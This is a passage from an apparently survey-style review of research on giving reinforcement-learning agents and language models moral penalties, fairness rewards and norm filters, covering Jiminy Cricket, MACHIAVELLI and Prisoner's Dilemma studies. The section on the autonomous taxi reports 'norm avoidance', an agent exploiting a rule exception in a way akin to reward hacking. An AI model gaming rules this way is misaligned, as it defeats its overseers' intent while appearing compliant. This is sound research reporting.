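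The fixed penalty had a perfect record, but many of these dilemmas were easy tests because the agent gives up only a few steps to do the right thing. A ten-step detour to a lever subtracts 1 point, while breaking the top norm subtracts almost 50, so a much smaller penalty weight would also have worked. Designers usually have difficulty finding a weight that is large enough but doesn't make the agent quit, and that difficulty hardly arises here.

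The penalty weight alone does not show how strong a penalty is. Where the agent could save people only by sacrificing itself, it stood to lose 100 points, so a single penalty of 50 should not have been enough to make it do so. Yet the fixed-penalty learner often sacrificed itself. The paper's formula, as written, penalises harm to people again at every later step of the episode, so the total penalty may have been several times 50.

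The choice of measure may explain why CPO did badly in Safety Gym and well here. Safety Gym measures whether an agent's cost stays under the cap, while MoralityGym gives partial credit. The CPO learner that scored 0.890 in the lever problem must still have let some avoidable harm happen, so it broke its cap of 0 and would have failed by Safety Gym's standard.

These results don't show that a fixed penalty is generally better than a constraint. The Craftax study is the fairer comparison because it tried several strengths of each method with the same code, and it found no difference in average results. As in the courtyard, the practical difference is that a designer using penalties has to know how many points a violation is worth to the agent (about 2.5 per kill in No Killing), while a designer using the Lagrangian method only has to set a cap.

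### Filtering actions instead of changing the reward

Some researchers leave the task reward unchanged and restrict which actions the agent may choose. Before each move, a program called a norm supervisor, or shield, removes the actions forbidden in the current situation, and the agent picks from the rest. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* identifies two weaknesses in a supervisor of this kind by Neufeld and colleagues. The supervisor checks one move at a time, so it may permit an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. And when every action is forbidden, the agent has to break a rule without having learned which violation is least serious.

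The thesis proposes an alternative called π-NoCCHIO, in which the supervisor evaluates the result of each action during training. For each action, the agent learns separate estimates of the expected task return and the expected number of violations. At every step, it considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and takes the one with the highest expected return among them.

In one example, an autonomous taxi wants to pick up a customer in a city, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. It has learned these estimates:

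| Action | Expected return | Expected violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi removes the first two actions and drives at 50 km/h. With a single combined reward, it would have made the same choice only if the penalty were more than 40.

The supervisor can also handle exceptions. It contains a simple model of each interested party, such as the taxi company and the police, and works out which of their arguments hold up against the others. For example, stopping on the road is forbidden, but the company's model provides the argument that taxis need to collect passengers. The police model provides the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exception and restores the ban. After training, the designer can remove these models because the agent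 has already learned which actions lead to violations.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* argues against using penalties to discourage violations because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. The argument is sound for unlimited rewards, but it doesn't apply to the thesis's own experiments, which use a 10 × 10 grid and episodes of at most 60 steps. Rewards there are limited, so a large enough penalty exists.

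In the first experiment, the taxi trained for 2 million steps under three norms. It finished with a return of 77 out of a possible 79 and no violations. This shows that the method works in a small world, but the thesis includes no penalty or Lagrangian agent trained on the same task. Singh and colleagues left shields out of their comparison, observing that a shield makes the safety a property of the machinery rather than the agent. Neither study therefore shows whether filtering actions prevents more harm than a well-chosen penalty.

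A strict filter can also be too sensitive to small errors. If the taxi estimates 0.001 violations for one action and 0.002 for another, it will reject the second even if that action has a much higher return and the difference between the estimates is only noise. The thesis therefore tests a version that tolerates a small margin. With a margin of one violation, the taxi took a short cut across a pavement and earned more. The margin brings back a limited trade-off between harm and reward. Because it applies to each decision separately, an agent that uses it repeatedly could accumulate many violations.

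### Obeying the rule and defeating its purpose

The taxi also found a way round one of its norms without breaking it. In a version of the task where waiting had no penalty, it delayed collecting its passenger until the evening, when an exception for lateness allowed it to speed. The thesis calls this norm avoidance. It resembles reward hacking, except that the agent exploits an exception in the rules instead of a fault in the reward. Every action the taxi took was permitted, so a perfect filter would not prevent this, and neither would a penalty or a cap based on the same detector.

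The proposed remedy tracks whether the agent caused the exception. If the agent's choices made the norm lapse, any later departure from that norm still counts against the agent, ranked just below a real violation. For example, a tram may speed up if an accident made it late, but not if it is late because it waited too long at a stop to collect more passengers.

The thesis tests this on six small problems with known outcomes. An agent that only maximises reward behaves correctly in one of them, and an agent with the basic remedy does so in four. A second version of the remedy, which also ranks reaching the goal and choosing the most compliant route to it, works in five. A third version works in all six, but both the second and third need the designer to mark which states count as goals.

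The problem that separates the last two versions is open to dispute. A household uses less than its share of a common energy pool so that it can give some to its neighbours, which also makes it eligible to buy cheap energy from the national grid. The thesis treats the purchase as legitimate because sharing was a worthwhile goal in its own right. It accepts that others may disagree, and on their view the second version gets all six right.

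## Experiments on fairness and cooperation among several agents

A detector can count broken fences one at a time, but unfairness depends on how the parties' payoffs compare. A designer who wants to penalise it must therefore first decide what to measure. Suppose a task for two agents can end in three ways:

| Payoffs | Total | Minimum | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 0 |
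| (9, 3) | 12 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose two agents can receive rewards of either (9, 3) or (4, 4). Maximising the total selects (9, 3), while maximising the minimum and minimising the gap both select (4, 4). If (2, 2) replaces (4, 4), maximising the minimum selects (9, 3), but minimising the gap selects (2, 2), which is worse for both agents, a problem philosophers call levelling down.

A designer can combine two of these measures by maximising the total minus λ × gap. The outcome (9, 3) then scores 12 − 6λ and (4, 4) scores 8, so (4, 4) scores higher once λ exceeds 2/3. Above λ = 1, taking a point from the richer agent raises the score, because the total falls by 1 but the narrower gap adds λ. At λ = 2, for example, (9, 3) scores 0 and (3, 3) scores 6, so an agent would raise its score by destroying six points that nobody else receives.

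### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that rules out levelling down. It is called the generalised Gini welfare function, and it comes from economists' work on income inequality. It sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

welfare = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + … , with w₁ > w₂ > … > 0

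The weights add up to 1. If there are two people and the worse-off person's weight, w₁, is 2/3, then (10, 0) scores 3.3, (4, 4) scores 4 and (9, 3) scores 5. The equal outcome, (4, 4), scores highest only if w₁ is above 5/6.

The function has three properties that Siddique and colleagues require of a fair rule. Welfare rises when one person gains and nobody loses, and it stays the same when two people swap payoffs. It also rises when a richer person gives a poorer one less than the difference between their payoffs. For example, a transfer that changes the payoffs from (9, 3) to (8, 4) raises welfare from 5 to 5.3.

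For two people, the formula is ½ × [total − (w₁ − w₂) × gap]. This is the earlier gap penalty with λ = w₁ − w₂. Because that difference is always below 1, λ never reaches the level at which destroying payoffs becomes worthwhile. The rule is close to maximising the total when the weights are almost equal, and close to max–min when w₁ has nearly all the weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this function.

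Siddique and colleagues compared standard learning algorithms, trained on the average payoff, with modified versions trained on Gini welfare. They used three simulations, in which an agent manages sea otters and the abalone they eat, controls the traffic lights where four roads meet, or divides bandwidth among 16 computers. The modified versions had higher Gini welfare in all three, as expected, but they also did better on a separate measure of inequality. With the otters and abalone, they raised the density of the scarcer species but lowered the combined density. At the traffic lights, average waiting times rose, though Siddique and colleagues consider the loss limited.

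In these tests, the weights halved from each agent to the next, starting with the worst-off. With 16 computers, the four worst-off had about 94% of the total weight and the best-off had about one part in 65,000. With only two agents, the same rule gives the better-off one a third of the weight.

The fairest policy may also have to randomise. If the only possible outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 10), each scores 3.3, but a coin toss between them gives both people 5 on average, which scores 5. As with caps on violations, the ranking depends on whether the designer applies the function before or after averaging. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to each episode before averaging. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this cannot guarantee fairness, and applies it to average returns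 instead. That seems right when the same people take part in many episodes, because their gains and losses even out. If every episode involves different people, the coin toss leaves half of them with nothing, which the average returns don't show.

Fan and colleagues' main example is Nash welfare, which for two people is the square root of the product of their payoffs. Payoffs of (9, 3) score 5.2 and payoffs of (4, 4) score 4, but any outcome that leaves someone with nothing, such as (10, 0), scores 0, the lowest possible score. They prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, even approximately and even in worlds small enough to list every state. Their practical method is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but it did better than a weighted sum in experiments.

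### Fair decisions that widen a gap

The fairest choice can also depend on whether earlier payoffs are included. Suppose Ann receives 4 on Monday, and on Tuesday an agent can give either 5 to Ann or 3 to Ben. The worse-off person's payoff has a weight of 2/3 and the better-off person's has a weight of 1/3. If only Tuesday is included, giving to Ann scores 1.7 and giving to Ben scores 1. If both days are included, giving to Ann leaves her with 9 and Ben with 0, which scores 3, while giving to Ben leaves Ann with 4 and him with 3, which scores 3.3. Siddique and colleagues show more generally that the fair policy can change with the starting state.

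The problem is harder when decisions also change people's prospects, as in lending. Suppose a lender must approve the same share of applicants from two groups. A borrower's credit score rises by 10 after repayment and falls by 40 after a default. Borrowers in group A repay 90% of the time and those in group B 70% of the time. The average change per borrower is then

group A: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5

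group B: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5

The lender follows the rule in every round, and each round widens the gap between the two groups' borrowers by 10 points. Refusing group B altogether would have widened it by only 5. If a default subtracted 10 points instead of 40, the averages would be +8 and +4, so equal approval would widen the gap by 4 points and refusal would widen it by 8. Whether the same rule widens the gap more or less than refusal therefore depends on how many points a default subtracts.

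D'Amour and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fairness is not Static* that researchers should use simulations to study such long-term effects. They used a toolkit described in Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, which takes lending as its first example and points out that the usual tests, based on error rates, leave out time and context. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports a similar conclusion from another 2020 study, which found that fairness constraints can reinforce an existing disparity and that the same constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. A constraint helped only when the "leg-up" it gave people outweighed a loss of motivation.

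In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, loan applicants can also stop applying if they think the bank treats them unfairly. A bank that measures fairness only among its remaining applicants will therefore overlook those it has driven away. The simulation revealed trade-offs between accuracy, keeping applicants and long-term fairness that a test at a single moment would miss. *Simulating Eutopia*, which models how credit affects wealth, criticises earlier research for measuring disparities in a lender's predictions instead of how people fare afterwards. The choice of measure affects the penalty a designer would set. In the lender example, a penalty on unequal approval rates would subtract nothing from the lender's reward, while a penalty on the later gap in credit scores would subtract more every round.

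### Penalties for having more or less than others

In all these examples, one agent makes decisions for everyone. When each agent learns for itself, the designer can instead make each agent's reward depend on how its payoff compares with others'. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took such a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. In a group of N agents, agent i receives

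Uᵢ = rᵢ − α ÷ (N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β ÷ (N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its own payoff and each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. In their games, agents earn rewards at different times, so the formula compares running totals that fade gradually.

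The experiments used two games for five agents, in which each apple is worth 1. In Cleanup, waste flows into a river and stops apples from growing in a separate field. Somebody has to leave the field and clean the river, but each agent earns more by staying to pick apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples. The chance of regrowth per step is 5% with at least three apples nearby, 0.5% with one and zero with none, so a patch never recovers if the agents pick every apple in it. In both games, an agent can fine another, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the other's.

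Selfish agents did badly in both games, and each penalty helped mainly in one of them:

| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having more than others (guilt) | Large improvement when all five agents had it | Small improvement when all five had it |
| Having less than others (envy) | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

In Cleanup, the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt penalty is to clean the river, because this produces apples for the others. In the groups where the penalty worked, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Fines are less useful in Cleanup because they don't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, cooperation means leaving apples unpicked. The guilt penalty is a noisy guide to this because it depends on a fast-changing layout of apples, while an agent is fined just as it takes too many.

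An agent with the envy penalty would issue fines because, under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, fining a richer agent can raise its own score. The best values Hughes and colleagues found were α = 5 and β = 0.05. With payoffs of (9, 3), the poorer agent scores 3 − 5 × 6 = −27. If it fines the richer one, the payoffs become (−41, 2) and its score rises to −0.15, although the group's total payoff falls from 12 to −39. In Harvest, the fines preserved the apples but cancelled out much of the reward for eating them.

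Timing seems to explain much of the benefit. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the improvement disappeared. This suggests that the penalties work partly by alerting agents early to damage they would otherwise notice too late. Similarly, a penalty that arrives late needs a larger weight.

A smaller test shows levelling down directly. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent can press a button that removes the richer one's remaining apples. Agents with the envy penalty pressed it, although they gained no apples. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other agents can easily exploit those with the guilt penalty, which is why it worked only when the whole group had it.

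They compared these agents only with selfish ones. They rejected a shared reward as a baseline, partly because it assumes away how individuals come to cooperate, and partly because an agent can receive credit for others' work. These are good reasons in a study of how cooperation arises, but without that baseline the results don't show whether a designer who simply wants the river clean would do better with an inequality penalty or with a reward for the group's total.

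### When the agents start out unequal

The formula treats any difference in payoff as a sign of unfairness. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show that this can backfire when agents have different opportunities. In their example, two prisoners can cooperate with each other or defect, and one of them always gets five extra years because of an earlier conviction. The payoffs are years in prison, with the first offender's listed first:

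| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First offender cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First offender defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The repeat offender normally gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. An envy penalty of α = 1, meant to promote fairness, raises that gain to 4, because the repeat offender then scores −6 − 5 = −11 if both cooperate and −5 − 2 = −7 if it alone defects.

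Demir and colleagues solve this by rescaling each agent's payoffs, from 0 for its worst result to 1 for its best, before comparing them. When both cooperate, each scores 0.67 and neither receives a penalty. If the repeat offender defects against a cooperator, it scores 1 and the other 0, so the guilt penalty now applies to the defector. They also hold agents with more influence on the environment to a higher standard, and have agents rely on local feedback instead of direct knowledge of others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also seeks cooperation without that knowledge. In versions of the standard games with unequal agents, Demir and colleagues found that cooperation emerged faster with their changes than with the original formulas.

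With rescaling, the comparison is about whether each agent is doing its part rather than whether the two are equally well off. Rescaling removes the five extra years from the comparison, which is reasonable if the longer sentence is deserved, but it would also remove them if they resulted from prejudice. In the longer games, each agent's scale runs from its lowest to its highest running total so far, so an agent that has never had more than one apple could score a perfect 1 whenever it has a single apple.

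### Moral rewards in two-player games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several moral theories by giving each one its own reward. Their agents do not receive the game's payoffs directly, apart from the selfish one:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
| --- | --- |
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff |
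| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum) |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

A sixth agent mixes the two virtue rewards in equal parts. The researchers paired the agents in every combination and had each pair play three games, with 10,000 rounds per run and 100 runs:

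| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (cooperator, defector) | Both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

In all three games, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with one another every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent exploited all four in every run.

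For most of them, this follows from the formula. Against a partner that always defects, the utilitarian agent produces a total of 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so its reward is highest when it cooperates, even though its partner gets 4 and it gets 1. The kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating whatever its partner does. The mixed agent scores 0.7 when its partner exploits it and 0.5 when it defects in return, so adding the equality reward does not protect it from exploitation.

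The deontological agent cooperates steadily even with a constant defector, probably because of how the program breaks ties and not because of the moral theory. Its rule forbids defecting only against a partner that has just cooperated, so against a constant defector both of its actions earn 0 and it would lose nothing by retaliating. Its value estimates start at 0, and the formula keeps them exactly equal.

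The equality agent avoided exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting against the selfish agent, which gives both a payoff of 2. But half of its runs against another equality agent ended in mutual defection. It also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute its uncooperative behaviour to slow learning, and report that it moves towards full cooperation in longer runs. This makes sense when the partner always cooperates, because only cooperation then gives equal payoffs. But when two equality agents meet, (2, 2) and (3, 3) both earn the maximum reward of 1, so moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would not increase their reward. Across the three games, the equality reward produced less equality than the other moral rewards did.

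Some results also suggest that the selfish agent had not finished learning. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting earns a higher reward than cooperating in the Volunteer's Dilemma (5 versus 4) and a lower one in the Stag Hunt (4 versus 5). A fully trained selfish agent should therefore always exploit such a partner in the Volunteer's Dilemma and never in the Stag Hunt. The selfish agent did so in a little over half of the Volunteer's Dilemma runs and in up to 43% of the Stag Hunt runs. These percentages are more useful for showing which pairings are vulnerable than for estimating how often exploitation would happen.

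### Combining several principles

*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) also mixes moral principles, using a method called PriENE. Its agents gather berries on a grid. Each agent can collect only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful, but agents can throw berries to one another. An episode ends after 200 steps or when every agent has died.

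After each action, the agent checks whether three measures have improved, worsened or stayed the same. They are the total wellbeing of the group (utilitarian), the wellbeing of the worst-off agent (maximin), and the sum of everyone's differences from the average (egalitarian). PriENE averages the three signals and adds the result to the ordinary reward. The researchers compared it with societies that used one principle each and with an egoistic society that used none:

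| Measure | PriENE | Egalitarian | Maximin | Utilitarian | Egoistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fewest berries | 2.81 | 3.23 | 2.09 | 1.96 | 2.06 |
| Most berries | 35.00 | 29.28 | 37.95 | 42.90 | 35.48 |
| Total berries | 78.64 | 65.82 | 79.51 | 77.14 | 69.12 |
| Steps survived | 106.85 | 94.83 | 106.20 | 100.55 | 95.08 |

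PriENE beat each principle on the measure that the principle is supposed to improve, with less inequality than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian one. This means that none of the three societies had found the best policy for its own measure.

This is because the single-principle agents were not trained to maximise those measures. They still received the ordinary reward, and the added signal showed only the direction of a change. An action that raised the group's total by a lot earned the same bonus as one that raised it slightly. The maximin signal also gave no feedback when an action left the worst-off agent's wellbeing unchanged, which may have been most of the time. Averaging three signals gives the agent feedback more often, so it could help the agent learn even if the designer cared about only one of the principles.

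The baselines were weak on some measures. The maximin society's minimum of 2.09 is barely above the egoistic society's 2.06, so beating it means little. The egalitarian society had the highest minimum of all, and the maximin society had the highest total. PriENE had more total berries than the utilitarian society, but this seems to be because it survived longer. Dividing the average totals by the average episode lengths gives about 0.74 berries per step for PriENE and 0.77 for the utilitarian society.

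Some of the differences are also very small, such as 0.37 against 0.38 for inequality. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report averages without a measure of spread, so chance could explain the smallest differences. PriENE still looks like a good compromise, since it came first or second on every measure except the most berries held by one agent. Testing whether it outperforms the principles would require comparing it with versions of them whose rewards reflect the size of each change, each tried at several strengths.

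The egalitarian society also shows that greater equality can leave the group with less overall. Compared with the egoistic society, its worst-off agent had 1.17 more berries, but its best-off had 6.2 fewer and the total was 3.3 lower. This was not pure levelling down, because the poorest agent benefited. PriENE has a different weakness. If an action improves the total and narrows the differences but hurts the worst-off agent, two of the three signals are positive and so is their average. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative in which a single negative signal makes the combined signal negative.

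### Who else is learning

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studies mixed populations, unlike a berry-harvesting society in which all the agents followed the same principles. Each population has 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the eight other types. The nine types are a selfish agent, four unmixed moral types and four antisocial types whose rewards are roughly the opposite of the moral ones. One antisocial type, for example, gets a reward of 5 for every defection. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent sees what the others did last, chooses a partner and plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

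Tennant and colleagues found that some moral types steered selfish agents towards more cooperation. Partner choice makes this possible, because other agents may choose a selfish agent less often if it always defects. But only some of the moral rewards give an agent a reason to be selective. In this version of the game, a cooperating utilitarian agent earns 6 with a cooperator and 4 with a defector, so it does better to avoid defectors. When they cooperate, a kindness agent earns 5 and a deontological agent earns 0 whoever the partner is, so neither loses reward by continuing to choose a partner that exploits it.

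The study also describes earlier experiments by McKee and colleagues (2020), who varied how much agents cared about others' payoffs. Agents trained in mixed populations learned policies that worked in a wider range of situations. Populations of only altruists collected more total reward but shared it less equally.

Whether agents learn to cooperate can depend on the other learners, even when the reward stays the same. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studied populations of agents that adjust how readily they return cooperation and forgive defection. When all the agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When each agent instead had a random rate between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average of 0.2, the agents learned to return cooperation and sometimes forgive defection, and their payoffs were close to the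 best the group could achieve.

Fairness rewards are difficult to compare because a penalty might appear to produce cooperation in one population and fail in another whose members learn at different speeds. Ghasemi and Crowley propose changing a trained agent's partners, which would reveal whether selfish agents can exploit it. Researchers would also need to repeat the training with different mixtures of learners, because changing partners after training cannot show whether the same reward would have produced cooperation if the agent had trained with others.

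## Text games and language models trained with moral rewards

Harm is easy to detect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent has only two possible moves, but most harms are harder to recognise. In a text game, the program describes a scene in words and the player chooses or types a response, so a single game can include theft, lying, cruelty to animals and failure to help someone who is hurt. Researchers have labelled such behaviour scene by scene in existing games. They can then train an agent to win, count how often it behaves harmfully, and test whether a language model can detect that behaviour.

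### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 adventure games by the 1980s games company Infocom. A team of students learned the games' programming language, read over 400,000 lines of code in six months and marked the morally significant events. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The harm score for an episode is the sum of the seriousness ratings for all the harm the agent does to others.

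The games' points are a poor guide to moral behaviour. One game awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another gives none for helping an old man. In solutions written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral.

The agent in these experiments gets a list of possible commands from GPT-2, an early language model, and uses Q-learning to estimate how many points each is likely to lead to. The detector is another language model, RoBERTa, trained on short descriptions of everyday right and wrong. It receives each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and flags the command if its immorality score passes a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the students' labels for scoring and did not give them to the detector.

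They used the detector in two ways. The first was an ordinary penalty, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent took a flagged action. The second, called policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of a flagged action's value before it chose. Suppose the agent expects 4 points from stealing a lamp and 3 from the best harmless command. The penalty lowers the value of stealing to 3.5, so the agent still steals the lamp, while policy shaping lowers it to −6, so the agent chooses the harmless command.

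They also repeated both methods with a perfect detector, which read the students' labels:

| Method | Harm score per episode | Share of game completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, learned detector | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, learned detector | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, perfect detector | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect detector | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Random play | 2.75 | 0.88% |
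| Expert solution | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the learned detector reduced harm by 39%. (The figure in the paper's text is 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) More than half of that reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and harm rose in three others.

Improving the detector reduced harm much more than changing how the agent used it. Replacing the learned detector with the perfect one lowered the harm score under policy shaping from 1.90 to 0.13. With the learned detector, switching from the penalty to policy shaping lowered the score only from 2.15 to 1.90.

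The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 10 because it effectively bans a flagged action, but they tried only one penalty, 0.5, which may have been too small.

Policy shaping has an advantage that doesn't depend on strength. An agent trained with a penalty has to commit a violation to learn the penalty, whereas policy shaping can stop the first attempt. It reduced harm at every stage of training. But it evaluates an action before the consequences are known. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a penalty can take those consequences into account, and suggest combining the two methods.

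Policy shaping also fails when every available command is flagged. It subtracts 10 from each command's value, so their order stays the same and the agent chooses as if there were no detector. The method cannot steer the agent towards the lesser harm because a flagged theft receives the same penalty as a flagged murder.

The agents completed about as much of each game with these methods as without them, but less than 4% either way. To finish the games, the experts accumulated an average harm score of 14.12, although their solutions include few unnecessary immoral acts. A more capable agent would therefore face conflicts between scoring points and behaving morally that these agents rarely reached. However, Hendrycks and colleagues started agents at five different places in each game, so the tests cover more than the opening scenes.

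### MACHIAVELLI and steering a trained agent

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of choices instead of typing commands. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, each choice always leads to the same next scene, so the labels on that scene also apply to the choice.

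The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, killing, stealing and spying. They also record how much physical, economic or social power the player gains, and whether other characters' wellbeing falls. The labels don't grade violations by seriousness, so a scene with a white lie, which counts as deception, adds as much to the total as a scene with a killing.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the games. One learned to maximise game points. Another, designed by the benchmark's creators, learned with an "artificial conscience", a form of policy shaping applied throughout training. Two more used the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, one with an instruction to behave morally and one without.

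Mujtaba and colleagues also tested their own method, which leaves the trained agent as it is and changes how it chooses during play. They trained a separate classifier for each type of harm. At each scene, the classifier gives higher probabilities to choices that seem less harmful, and the method mixes these with the probabilities from the trained agent:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

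Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9, and the classifier gives killing a probability of 0.05. With α = 0.5, the mixture still gives killing a probability of 0.475. With α = 0.8, this falls to 0.22.

In the results, points are a percentage of the maximum, and random play scores 100 on the other two measures:

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
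| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 with moral instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

Training on points alone led to 62% more violations than random play. The artificial conscience removed nearly all of that increase and lost only 2 points. Steering with α = 0.2 led to about the same number of violations but lost more than 10 points. The artificial conscience was a much better compromise between points and violations. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms it on ethical behaviour, which is true at higher values of α.

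The mixing formula may explain why even light steering lowered the score so much. If the agent draws its choices from the mixture, then with α = 0.2 one choice in five comes from the classifier, which doesn't take winning into account. The chance that ten consecutive choices all come from the trained agent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a ten-step plan will usually break down even if none of its steps is harmful.

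Steering is more useful against a single chosen harm. The table's violation figures average over agents that were each steered away from one type of harm, so they understate how much steering reduces the targeted harm. With α = 1, an agent steered away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience. At that setting, though, the trained agent has no influence, and the steered agent scores no more points than random play.

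Reducing one harm can increase another. Killing and deception were negatively correlated, probably because the games often let a player lie to someone instead of killing them. Most people would welcome fewer killings in exchange for more lies, but a total that counts both equally would not show this as an improvement.

The method also works in reverse. Mujtaba and colleagues took agents trained with the artificial conscience and steered them towards killing. At α = 0.8, the agents' killing score rose to 163, about the same as that of agents trained on points alone. The researchers present this as useful when the original training had the wrong target. It also means that someone who controls how a trained agent chooses its actions can undo its moral training without retraining it.

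Scores varied widely between games. For the agent trained on points, the killing score had a mean of 162 and a standard deviation of 190. With only ten games, the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

The Llama 2 results are weak evidence about language models in general. The model scored about as many points as random play, so it may have committed few violations because it wasn't pursuing the goal effectively. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4, and Mujtaba and colleagues chose an open model so that others could repeat the test. Both models date from 2023. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes a more recent benchmark that replaces adventure stories with simulated databases and file systems. Its 4,128 scenarios test whether agents complete their tasks without breaking rules. The 847 rules come from sources such as data-protection law,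 the EU AI Act and computer-security standards.

### Moral rewards for language models

Policy shaping changes which action an agent chooses, but a moral reward can also change the language model itself. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, using utilitarian and deontological rewards adapted from their earlier experiments.

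These rewards are easy to inspect, and they need no learned detector, because the program can read the model's move directly. Tennant and colleagues propose them as a more transparent and cheaper alternative to collecting people's preferences between answers. They also trained a model first on its own game payoff and then on a moral reward, and found that it could unlearn the selfish strategy. This matters because designers often start with a model that someone else has trained.

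Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other two-player games. In *MoralReason* (2025), An and Du question how much this proves, because the training was long and the new games were similar to the old one. Cooperation in a Stag Hunt is also weak evidence that a model has learned a moral principle, because even a selfish player can do best by cooperating.

An and Du also object that rewarding only the final move ignores the reasoning behind it. They took 680 ambiguous moral scenarios with human annotations and added examples of how to reason about them under particular ethical frameworks. They wanted to train a model to apply a framework to new situations.

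### Rewarding actions and rewarding reasoning

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared the two approaches using two sizes of Gemma 2 (27 billion and 9 billion parameters) and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Each model played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that copied its previous move. There were three versions of the reward:

- the game payoff alone
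- the game payoff + 0.5 × a reward for moral actions
- the game payoff + 0.5 × a reward for moral reasoning

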